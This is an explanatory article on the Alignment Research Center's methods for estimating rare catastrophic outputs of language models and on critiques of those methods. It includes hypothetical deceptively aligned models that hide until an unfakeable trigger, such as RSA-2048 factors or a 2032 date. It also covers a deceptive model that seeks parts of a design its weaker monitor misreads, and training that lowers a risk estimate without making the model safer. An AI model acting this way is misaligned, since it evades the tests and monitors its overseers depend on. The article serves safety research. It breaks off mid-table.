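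For each model and distribution, the tests used 256 target tokens picked at random from those with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured by 2³² runs. Each method could use only about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that budget, random sampling would find an event of probability 10⁻⁷ less than once in 150 attempts.

### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q that favors the event. If D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of an input x under the two distributions, then

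p = the average of C(M(x)) × D(x)/Q(x), with x drawn from Q.

If Q produces an input a thousand times more often than the original distribution does, that input is given a thousandth of the weight. The formula is exact as long as Q assigns nonzero probability to every input that triggers the event.

Suppose the event happens only if the input ends in one particular pair of words, and D gives each word a probability of 10⁻⁴ in its position. Then p is 10⁻⁸. Let Q be the same as D, except that it picks the right word half of the time at each of the last two positions. About a quarter of the samples now trigger the event, each with weight (10⁻⁴/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the average over all samples is ¼ × 4 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸. A thousand samples from Q give a relative error of about 5.5%, while random sampling from D would need about 33 billion for the same error.

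The weakness of this method is that its accuracy depends on the choice of Q. Suppose a second pair of words also triggers the event, and D gives each of these words a probability of 10⁻³. The true probability is now about 10⁻⁶, but under Q the second pair appears only once in about four million samples. A run of a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it and give 10⁻⁸ again, which is a hundred times too low. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare run that includes the second pair gives an estimate far too high, which balances the average. But a single run will nearly always give an underestimate.

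Wu and Hilton build Q with gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the target token's score. Their first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each position separately. It gives every possible token v at position i a number sᵢ(v), which approximates how much v would raise the target's score on average. It then sets

Qᵢ(v) proportional to Dᵢ(v) × e^(sᵢ(v)/T),

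where T is an adjustable "temperature". If T is 2 and v would raise the score by 6, v becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely compared with a token that has no effect.

ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that scores the target highly only if the last two tokens are the same. No token raises the target's score on its own. ITGIS could favor one token in both positions, but it would then miss nearly all the other repeats.

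The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores whole inputs instead. It makes Q(x) proportional to D(x) × e^(S(x)/T), where S(x) is the target's score on the input x. Sampling from this Q directly is infeasible, because turning the proportions into probabilities would require running the model on every possible input, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step, it picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to Q. ARC adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts. MHIS therefore resembles automated red teaming, but it also records how likely each input it finds is under D.

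More recent work applies sampling to whole replies instead of single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that moves the sampling budget toward promising partial replies.

### Extrapolating from the final activations

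The other two methods don't need to find a triggering input. The simpler one is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). An analyst runs the model on random inputs, records how far the target token's logit (the score the model gives it) falls below the highest logit, and fits a Gaussian to these gaps. The estimate is the probability that the fitted Gaussian assigns to a gap of zero or less.

If the target is on average 15 points behind, with a standard deviation of 3, the gap closes at 5 standard deviations and the estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With a standard deviation of 3.3, the estimate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. A 10% increase in one fitted number raises the estimate almost tenfold, even if the gaps are Gaussian. Wu and Hilton included GLD only as a baseline.

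Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses more of the model's internal information. The last step of a language model, called the unembedding, multiplies the final activations by a matrix to get all the logits. QLD models the activations just before this step.

1. The analyst runs the model on n random inputs and records the final activations for each. A change of coordinates, called whitening, then gives every coordinate a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between them.
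2. In these coordinates, the analyst finds the shortest vector that makes the target token win. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest way for the event to happen.
3. As described earlier, each vector then splits into a part a along that direction and a remainder b, and the estimate is the share of the n² recombinations in which the target wins.

With 65,536 samples there are 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of real runs used to compute the ground truth. The computer can count the ones where the target has the highest logit without checking each combination. For any given b, every logit is linear in a, so the values of a that meet this condition form a single interval. After sorting the values of a, the computer can quickly count how many fall inside it.

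Suppose the target wins only if a and b are both unusually large, and each is large on one input in 10,000. The samples should contain six or seven large values of each, but the chance that any sample has both is less than one in a thousand. QLD pairs every sampled value of a with every sampled value of b, and about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations win. This is a fraction of 10⁻⁸, the correct probability if a and b are independent.

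Whitening only makes a and b uncorrelated, which is weaker than independent. Suppose b is large on one input in 10,000, and on those inputs a is strongly positive half of the time and strongly negative the other half. The correlation is zero. If the model outputs the target token only when b is large and a is strongly positive, the true probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵. QLD multiplies the separate probabilities of the two conditions, 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and gets 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 10,000 times too low. More samples would bring the estimate closer to this wrong value.

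QLD also works best when a and b contribute about equally to the event. If b made no difference, the n² combinations would contain only n different cases, and QLD would be no better than counting.

GLD and QLD both rely on real runs of the model and extrapolate only at the end, rather than passing a distribution through all the layers. If a model has a branch that activates only in 2032, and none of the sampled inputs activates it, the recorded activations contain no information about what the branch does, and recombining them can't supply it except by luck.

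### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a measure of error that works across four orders of magnitude. Ordinary squared error doesn't, because an error of 10% at 10⁻⁵ would outweigh any underestimate at 10⁻⁹. They used the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, the loss is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to e. If p is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ gives a ratio of 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ gives a ratio of 10 and a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. Underestimating by a factor of ten produces almost five times the loss of overestimating by the same factor.

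The loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an uncertain forecaster does best by giving an honest average. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the expected loss is smallest at their average, about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The squared error of the logarithm, a natural alternative, would favor 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of the average. (A footnote in ARC's post on the paper has the ratio upside down. That version would penalize overestimates more and wouldn't be proper.)

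The sampling methods often return an estimate of exactly zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, replacing every estimate x with axᶜ + b and choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss.

After this adjustment, both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than GLD. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models, but MHIS did better on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS can't represent. The results also varied a fair amount across the eight distributions.

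GLD barely did better than the best constant, a single estimate used for every token. Random sampling did about as well as that constant, because nearly all its estimates are zero and the adjustment turns every zero into b. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the best constant would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, with an average loss of 2.4.

### Why ARC still prefers extrapolation

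ARC says it is "ultimately more excited" about activation extrapolation, even though the sampling methods did better in the tests. It gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Both sampling methods would estimate a probability of zero for any chosen output, because they couldn't find an input that produces it, while the presumption of independence gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, as in the earlier hash calculation. Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation "non-constructive" because it can give a positive estimate without finding an input that produces the output.

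The example supports the general idea but not QLD. QLD's smallest possible positive estimate is 1/n², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 65,536 samples, so it would almost certainly return zero for the hash as well. To avoid this, an estimator would have to assume independence between all 256 bits, not just between two parts of the final activations. ARC describes QLD as "an early proof of concept".

ARC also argues that using importance sampling to make a model safer would amount to ordinary adversarial training, whereas extrapolation might let developers train against inputs nobody has found. It acknowledges that its sampling methods are fairly simple and that more advanced ones might have done better. Sampling's lead over extrapolation in 2024 may therefore understate how well sampling can do on events of this kind, and it doesn't show which approach is better for triggers that no search could find.

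### Scoring without the true probabilities

Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment in the 2024 scoring because Wu and Hilton chose a, b and c for each token using the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same group. A developer with a real model wouldn't have these probabilities, which the estimator is supposed to find.

The adjustment can hide large faults. If a method overestimates every probability by a factor of 100, setting a to 0.01 removes the error. If a method returns zero for half of the tokens, b replaces those zeros with a reasonable guess. The 2024 scores therefore measure how close the corrected estimates are to the true probabilities, but a developer would have to use the uncorrected estimates.

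Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no such correction, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. It takes every value t between the estimate and the true probability p, and adds up

|t − p| / (t + ε)^α.

It then multiplies the total by p^(α−2), so that errors by the same factor cost about the same at any probability. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If ε is zero, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 treats the two kinds of error equally. The loss for different errors is then:

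| Estimate wrong by a factor of | α = 1.5, too high or too low | α = 2, too high | α = 2, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

The loss for a zero estimate is finite but depends heavily on ε. With the values of ε in the main experiments, the loss for estimating zero when the true probability is 10⁻⁷ is about 330 when α is 1.5 and about 300,000 when α is 2.

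### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that adapts multilevel splitting to a model's final activations. Splitting calculates a tiny probability as the product of larger ones, each for a step common enough to measure. To estimate how often a river rises 10 meters, one could estimate how often it rises 1 meter, how often a 1-meter rise becomes a 2-meter rise, and so on, then multiply the results.

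For a language model, the method tracks a margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The event happens when this margin reaches zero. The method first fits a distribution to the activations from 65,536 random inputs and then starts with 2,000 activation vectors. It sets a margin level that 40% of the vectors exceed and replaces the other 60% with copies of those above it. It then moves every vector through 900 small random steps that keep the vectors typical of the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that would take a vector back below the level. It repeats this with higher and higher levels until the margin reaches zero, then multiplies together the fractions of vectors kept at each level to estimate the event's probability. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, because 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

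The method doesn't need an input that triggers the behavior and, unlike QLD, it doesn't combine pieces of different samples. But its estimate is a probability under the fitted distribution, so a poor fit in the tail makes the estimate poor. Parulekar and Liu model each coordinate with a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. A value above 5 has a probability of about 2 in 1,000 under this distribution, compared with 3 in 10 million under a standard Gaussian.

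The choice between a Gaussian and a Student-t was tested on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, the hardest case. With a Gaussian, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with only one with the Student-t. A version that lets all the coordinates become extreme together removed the last failure. This suggests that some of the method's errors come from the standard version's assumption that the whitened coordinates are independent, but 12 tokens are too few to be sure.

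### When underestimates cost more

Parulekar and Liu ran all the methods except GLD on the 2024 benchmark without adjusting the estimates. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Layers | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
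| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD now does far better than both sampling methods, the opposite of the 2024 result. The main reason is that ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest tokens, and those zeros are no longer replaced. The exact size of their losses means little because a larger ε would make them much smaller. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which had wrongly rejected some valid solutions when looking for the shortest vector. The fix improved QLD's results, so the 2024 comparison somewhat understated its performance.

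Splitting has the lowest loss when α is 1.5, although it nearly ties with QLD on the 2-layer model, where the hexadecimal inputs account for two thirds of its total loss. When α is 2, QLD has the lowest loss for all three models. Changing α affects only the penalty, so the estimates are the same in both cases.

QLD usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes severely underestimates. How much those underestimates matter depends on α. Suppose one estimator is always 100 times too high, while another is ten times too high on half of the tokens and ten times too low on the rest. When α is 1.5, the first has a loss of 16 and the second a loss of 3.0. When α is 2, the first has the lower loss even though its errors are ten times larger, at 3.6 compared with about 4.1 for the second (the average of 1.4 and 6.7).

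A developer worried about catastrophes may well prefer the method that overestimates. For catastrophic-risk audits, Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α between 3 and 6, but an α that high barely penalizes overestimates. When α is 4, the loss is about 280 for an estimate ten times too low but only 0.162 for one ten times too high, and it can't exceed 0.167 however large the overestimate is. The loss is still smallest for a perfect estimate, but it differs little between a slightly cautious estimator and one that always reports a high risk.

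None of these methods is accurate yet in absolute terms. Every target has a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so guessing 10⁻⁷ for all of them would give a loss of at most 16.2 on any token when α is 1.5, and guessing 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ would give at most 6.0 when α is 2. Every average in the table is higher than the corresponding limit. The comparison is a little unfair, since a developer wouldn't know the range in advance, and a few very bad estimates dominate some of the averages. But the errors are large even without those estimates. On most distributions for the 1-layer model, QLD's loss is around 5 when α is 2, the same as if it overestimated every probability by a factor of about 400.

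Averaging several runs wouldn't reduce the error much. When Parulekar and Liu repeated 264 of the estimates five times, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error. Each method's error on a given token is nearly the same every time. Noise in the ground truth is also too small to explain the errors, although it affects the comparison for the rarest tokens.

Splitting is most useful for those rare tokens. With α at 1.5, splitting's loss for tokens that appeared 5 to 19 times in the 2³² reference runs was between 18 and 19 for all three models, while QLD's was between 95 and 139. For tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD did better on the 2-layer and 4-layer models.

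This accuracy takes a lot of computation. Splitting needs about as many full runs of the model as the other methods, but it then evaluates the last step so many times that each token takes 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD, and 3 to 7 times as long as with the sampling methods. It also has to start again for every token, whereas one set of brute-force runs covers the whole vocabulary. Judging by the published operation counts, splitting takes hundreds of times less arithmetic than brute force for a single token, but for 256 tokens the two differ by at most a factor of about two or three.

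## What the estimate is for and how accurate it must be

On the smallest language model, QLD's errors were typically about as bad as overestimating every probability by a factor of 400. A developer who had to show a regulator that a risk is below some limit couldn't rely on an estimate like that. The Alignment Research Center has two other uses in mind, which may tolerate larger errors. Developers could use the estimate to tell a deceptively aligned model from a benign one, or train M to make the estimate smaller.

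### Telling a deceptive model from a benign one

ARC's argument for the comparison has three premises:

1. However good a deceptively aligned model is at recognizing tests, it will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity and act catastrophically.
2. A benign model almost never acts catastrophically by accident, because catastrophic actions are too complex to stumble into.
3. An estimator can detect the resulting difference in p, even when both values are tiny.

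Suppose a deceptive engineering assistant suggests a working doomsday device on one input in 10¹², while a benign one does so by chance on one input in 10³⁰. A billion tests would most likely find nothing wrong with either. But a developer could still tell them apart with an estimator that could be off by a factor of a million in either direction, because its estimate would be at least 10⁻¹⁸ for the deceptive assistant and at most 10⁻²⁴ for the benign one.

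How often a deceptive model acts on a test input by mistake depends on how cautious it is. Suppose it acts only on inputs that are at least R times as likely in real use as under D. The probabilities of these inputs in real use add up to at most 1, so their probabilities under D add up to at most 1/R. If R is a trillion, the model acts on at most one test input in a trillion, but it must also pass up every real opportunity that a tester could plausibly have faked.

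The model gives up little if it can wait for something that testers can't fake. ARC's examples are a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects somebody to solve, and a prediction about the future that only the model knows how to make. Factoring RSA-2048 is such a puzzle. If D fills in a random 1,024-bit number where a factor should be, the number will be right with probability about 10⁻³⁰⁸ (assuming that both factors have that length). A model waiting for the factors would then look far safer than the benign assistant at 10⁻³⁰. ARC accepts that testers who can't produce the trigger won't detect this kind of deception, so the premise about mistakes is false for some of the most dangerous models.

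The premise about benign models is convincing for a doomsday device, which takes a long and unusual design. But some catastrophes need only one simple action, such as opening a valve fully in the wrong plant. A benign assistant that misreads a project description might suggest this far more often than once in 10³⁰ inputs. D might also include people who ask for a weapon, and a model that obeyed them would be dangerous without being deceptive. A high estimate would therefore be a good reason to investigate a model, but wouldn't prove that it is deceptive. (False alarms from the detector could also hide the difference between the two models.)

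ARC thinks an estimator only needs to detect that a model might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, not work out how often a benign model has accidents. A questioner at Hilton's talk asked whether the real goal was then to find the feature that checks for 2032, and whether the probability still mattered. Hilton replied that ARC uses the estimation problem to motivate algorithms that search a model's structure for such possibilities.

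The estimator can be wrong by many orders of magnitude as long as it doesn't miss the mechanism that produces the catastrophic behavior. In the earlier example of ten checks with a common cause, treating the checks as independent made the estimate too low by a factor of 10¹⁸. The same error here would lower the deceptive assistant's estimate from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³⁰, the same as the benign assistant's.

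### Training against the estimate

*Competing with sampling* describes how training might work. Developers build a detector, for example from several copies of GPT-5 that investigate M's output together. They then adjust D to maximize p while adjusting M to minimize it. Neyman, who wrote the post, considers this a good starting point for aligning a model but not a complete plan, partly because sampling is slow when catastrophes are rare.

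Sampling also limits what the training can achieve. Only inputs on which C fires contribute to an importance sampling estimate, so lowering the estimate means changing what M does on those inputs. This is adversarial training with weighted examples. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero and training can't lower it further.

A formula for p doesn't have this limitation. Suppose C fires when a certain activation exceeds a threshold t, and the estimator models this activation as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate is

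p = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ).

If the threshold is 8 standard deviations above the mean, p is about 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the chance of finding a catastrophe in a billion samples is less than one in a million. But the formula still shows that lowering the mean, μ, by a tenth of a standard deviation reduces p to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Because μ depends on the weights, developers can use the formula during training to calculate which weights to change, and by how much, without any example of a catastrophe.

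Developers would probably have to train on the logarithm of p, because a penalty of 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ has no noticeable effect next to an ordinary training loss of around 1. The natural logarithm of that penalty is −35, and the same small change in the mean lowers it by 0.8. But the logarithm is just as sensitive to errors. If the estimator wrongly halves a tiny probability, training rewards the model as much as if the probability had really halved.

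Developers could use an estimate to choose between models even if it has no usable derivative, and Hilton describes selecting models that don't cause the catastrophe. ARC connects its approach to relaxed adversarial training, an older proposal in which the attacker no longer has to produce a specific catastrophic input. Matolcsi says the estimate can then serve as "a number you can make go down", even if nobody trusts it as a probability. He finds this promising and thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful. Wu and colleagues' distillation experiment showed that training on a calculated average can work, but it didn't involve a rare event.

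### Estimates that training can exploit

An estimate used for training has to stay accurate while the training changes M. A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, the forum post announcing the 2025 funding call, thought that estimating rare misbehavior could help with alignment (building an AI system that does what its developer intended) if the estimate met this condition, so that developers could "put optimization pressure against it". The commenter noted that the call didn't make this a core requirement, and didn't expect researchers to achieve it.

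Training can lower the estimate without making the model safer. Suppose C fires when a score exceeds 9. The score is 10 on one input in a million and follows a standard normal distribution on the rest, so p is 10⁻⁶. An estimator that fits a Gaussian to the mean and variance returns about 10⁻¹⁹, because the rare inputs hardly affect either. If training then halves the spread of the ordinary scores, the estimate falls to about 10⁻⁷², but the true probability is still 10⁻⁶.

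This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimize for it. Matolcsi lists it among his main worries about ARC's plan. The estimator has to be accurate for every model that training might produce, not just for M before training, and training favors the models whose risk the estimator underestimates.

Even an exact value of p wouldn't remove the danger, because p can fall when a deceptive model loses its harmful aims, but also when it gets better at recognizing tests, which corresponds to a larger R in the calculation above. Adjusting D at the same time counteracts the better test recognition by moving D toward inputs that still fool the model, but this only helps if D can include inputs that convincing.

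### Why accurate estimates are hard in general

ARC acknowledges the more basic objection that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary function is at least NP-hard, even when a computer can evaluate the function quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve any NP-hard problem in every case.

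The Alignment Research Center's example comes from logic. Five variables, x₁ to x₅, are each true or false, and a formula combines them in three clauses:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

An assignment gives each variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a formula like this, with at most three terms per clause, has a satisfying assignment. Suppose a model acts catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies a certain formula. Then p is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. An estimator that was always within a factor of two of p would return zero for formulas with no satisfying assignment and a positive number for all others, so it would solve 3-SAT.

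Random sampling can easily estimate p to within 0.01 for any formula, but it is hard to tell zero from a tiny probability, such as 2⁻³⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹) for a formula with 300 variables and a single satisfying assignment.

ARC's simplest estimate treats the clauses as independent. Each clause is false only when all three of its terms are false, so it is true with probability 7/8, and the estimate is (7/8)³ ≈ 0.67. The true probability is 20/32 = 0.625. Each clause rules out 4 of the 32 assignments, and no assignment makes two clauses false, because any two clauses share a variable that appears with opposite signs. This leaves 32 − 12 = 20 satisfying assignments.

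Removing every "not" from the formula leaves the independence estimate at 0.67, but the clauses now tend to be true together. All three are false when all the variables are false, so together they rule out only 9 assignments instead of 12. The true probability rises to 23/32, or 0.72.

The error grows quickly in larger formulas. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and 200 random clauses of three different variables, again with no "not". The independence estimate is (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². But an assignment with 67 true variables makes each clause true with probability 0.966 instead of 0.875. Fewer than one assignment in 2,000 has that many true variables, but such assignments are far more likely to satisfy the formula.

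ARC therefore suggests fixing the number of true variables, treating the clauses as independent given that number, and then averaging over that number. For this formula the method gives about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is also the exact average over all random formulas of this kind. The original estimate was too low by a factor of about 800,000.

Other patterns need their own corrections. If one variable appears in 20 clauses, always without a "not", making it true satisfies all 20. Accounting for this raises the estimate that treats the clauses as independent by a factor of about seven. ARC proposes combining many such corrections by linear regression, which lowers the average squared error but can give probabilities below 0 or above 1. Each correction uses a pattern that somebody has noticed, and no known efficient method finds all such patterns.

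### An estimate as well informed as training

According to ARC, an estimate doesn't need to be accurate for every formula. Choosing the signs in the three-clause formula at random gives 2⁹ = 512 equally likely versions, whose average probability is exactly (7/8)³. The independence estimate is therefore a reasonable guess for any one of them, even though a particular version may have a probability of 0.625 or 0.72.

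The guess is no longer reasonable if somebody chose the formula for a purpose. Suppose an attacker picks a secret assignment and writes 1,000 clauses over 100 variables, making each clause true under that assignment. The independence estimate is about 10⁻⁵⁸. The true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, because at least one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments satisfies the formula. Somebody who sees only the clauses might treat them as random, but anybody who watched the attacker write them would know they aren't.

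Training also chooses a model for a purpose, so treating a trained M as a random network would give a terrible estimate. But ARC points out that a process as efficient as training can have the information about how M was chosen, because training itself has it. ARC therefore plans to update the estimate step by step during training, and hopes that something in this information would reveal any catastrophic behavior by M.

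Matolcsi spent a year at ARC and says he still can't explain what it means to know as much about a probability as the training process "knows". On one reading, the phrase refers to the probabilities a deceptive model uses when it plans, such as its estimate of when a trigger will appear. He argues that extracting such an estimate is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he doesn't see how passing distributions through the model's layers would help.

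He also thinks the standard is of little use for ordinary misbehavior, such as a chatbot that turns angry and unpredictable after certain prompts. A model probably contains no information about how often people will send those prompts, so an estimator that matches the model's knowledge could be badly wrong about how often the misbehavior will occur. This matters less for deliberate catastrophes, where developers mainly need to know that the mechanism exists.

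### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC stated this hope more precisely as the matching sampling principle, which Hilton calls a "bold conjecture". It concerns a network, which could be M and C together, with weights θ. The network's input consists of random bits, split into a context c and a remainder x. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c.

The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has a piece of advice no longer than a fixed multiple of θ's length, that together meet three conditions for any tolerance ε:

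- The estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its mean squared error, averaged over c, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves in that time.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of assuming that sampled inputs are typical of the rest.

The context c is included because without it, the advice could simply contain the answer. With a 100-bit context, there are 2¹⁰⁰ answers, too many for the advice to list. The error is averaged over c because requiring accuracy for every context would be too strict. A context could encode the hardest possible program, and the advice can't depend on c.

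ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that returns 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a difference this large must have a cause. Parts of the circuit may share inputs, as in (a and b) and (b and c), which is true with probability 1/8 rather than the 1/16 expected if the two parts were independent. Or the output may depend only on the first ten bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. If the estimator is given this fact as advice, it can find the exact answer in 1,024 runs.

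The plan is only practical if someone can find the advice. ARC's "train and explain" version therefore pairs every training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run. The explaining algorithm gets the same random choices as training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. This gives a clearer meaning to what the training process "knows". If explaining took as long as training, the total running time would double, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

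### Why matching isn't enough for rare events

The conjecture guarantees very little about rare events, because always answering zero has a lower mean squared error than sampling when the budget is well below 1/p runs, where p is the event's probability. If p is 10⁻¹² and the budget is a million runs, the error from answering zero is a million times smaller. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a less technical introduction to the conjecture, makes the same point about a "lazy estimator" that always predicts a lock will stay shut.

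An estimator could therefore meet the accuracy condition at this budget and still miss every rare catastrophe. ARC is also relying on an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling when the network is trained, because trained networks have more structure to exploit. This is reasonable, but the conjecture doesn't imply it. The estimator would have to beat sampling by an enormous factor to tell the deceptive assistant from the benign one.

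### Evidence for the conjecture

The best evidence comes from random problems. Besides the results for wide random networks, ARC reports methods that compete with sampling on random instances of two classic hard problems. One is estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a formula with randomly chosen terms, a version of the 3-SAT example. The other is estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. The permanent is similar to the determinant but much harder to compute. None of these problems needs advice, so the results don't test the part of the conjecture that matters most for trained models.

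ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights used a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer is trained. ARC planned to supply the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the network as advice, instead of using cumulant propagation. In 2025 it had a way to store the coefficients but was still looking for an efficient way to calculate the answer from them. Random recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, were also unsolved. ARC expected them to be much harder because interesting structure is more likely to arise in them by chance.

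The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC presents them as challenging tests for any method that aims to explain a network fully, yet they are far smaller than language models. Hilton acknowledged in 2025 that ARC hadn't shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers.

The tests on small language models are weaker evidence, and we can learn little from them about whether a mechanistic estimator with good advice could match sampling. Matolcsi calls Wu and Hilton's paper a negative result for ARC's methods because importance sampling did better than QLD. But QLD isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it assumes that its sampled activations are typical, and it was given no advice about the models.

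### What would refute it

A counterexample would be a network whose average output differs from the value expected from its structure by too much to be chance, with no short advice that accounts for the difference. ARC thinks this would be an "outrageous coincidence". It notes that if the conjecture held for programs with a fixed time limit, it would hold for every architecture, so researchers could also look for a counterexample among short programs. Refuting the train-and-explain version would require a training algorithm that builds in structure that no explaining algorithm using similar compute can track.

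Either would be difficult to prove, partly because a proof would have to cover every possible estimator and partly because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Hilton says that ARC can confidently classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not, but that other people can't yet check this. So if a critic presented an apparent counterexample, ARC could dispute whether it counts.

The conjecture is more likely to lose support through repeated failure on small trained networks. If researchers had the full record of how a thousand-parameter network was trained and still couldn't match sampling, they would have little reason to expect success with a trillion parameters. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, one of Matolcsi's critical posts, a researcher who had returned to ARC described its current answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" than those of 2025.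 The researcher thought this would help ARC succeed or fail faster.

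## Whether the detector can be trusted

Even an exact value of p only tells developers how often C fires. To learn anything about catastrophes from it, they also have to know how C goes wrong, and C may have to judge the work of a model smarter than itself. The Alignment Research Center wants C to meet two requirements:

- Whenever M's output would cause a catastrophe, C has a reasonable chance of flagging it.
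- Developers can find a version of M that does useful work and hardly ever sets C off.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A detector could catch every catastrophe by flagging every output, or let useful models avoid triggering it by flagging none. ARC says it doesn't know how to build a detector that meets both.

C doesn't have to be right most of the time to meet either requirement. Suppose C flags every design that contains a chemical missing from its reference book. Nearly all of these alarms would be false, but M could learn to use only the listed chemicals, and the alarms would stop. Developers would lose whatever useful work depended on the other chemicals.

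### A weaker model as the judge

In ARC's default plan, a weaker AI system that developers trust would examine the actions M suggests. It would get several advantages to make up for being weaker. It would have more time to think than M, so it could go through each part of a suggestion in detail. It could question M about what each part is for and look for inconsistencies in the answers. It could also run its own experiments to test M's claims and check for side effects, and it could flag any part it didn't understand as potentially catastrophic.

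The extra time may help less than it seems to. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi notes that AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how much smarter a model gets by thinking longer. He also asks whether the weaker model would stay trustworthy during a very long investigation, in which many copies of it might debate each other. He remembers only a vague proposal for checking this.

The weaker model can run experiments to get evidence that doesn't depend on M's honesty, but it can't test a suspected doomsday device by building one. The cautious rule covers only the parts of a design that the weaker model identifies as ones it doesn't understand. A deceptive M would therefore look for parts that the weaker model misinterprets without detecting the error.

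People can't always correct the weaker model's mistakes either. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that even optimists about monitoring and control expect these methods to fail eventually, when people who rely on untrusted advice can't recognize malicious behavior even after somebody points it out. He says nobody knows when this will happen. After that, nobody could reliably grade C's verdicts.

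### Misses, false alarms and blind spots

As before, h is the probability of a real catastrophe, d is the fraction of catastrophes that C catches, f is its false alarm rate on harmless outputs, and p = dh + f(1 − h). Suppose a deceptive assistant causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion and a benign one on one input in 10³⁰. The value of p for each assistant then depends on C:

| Detector | d | f | p, deceptive assistant | p, benign assistant |
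|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³⁰ |
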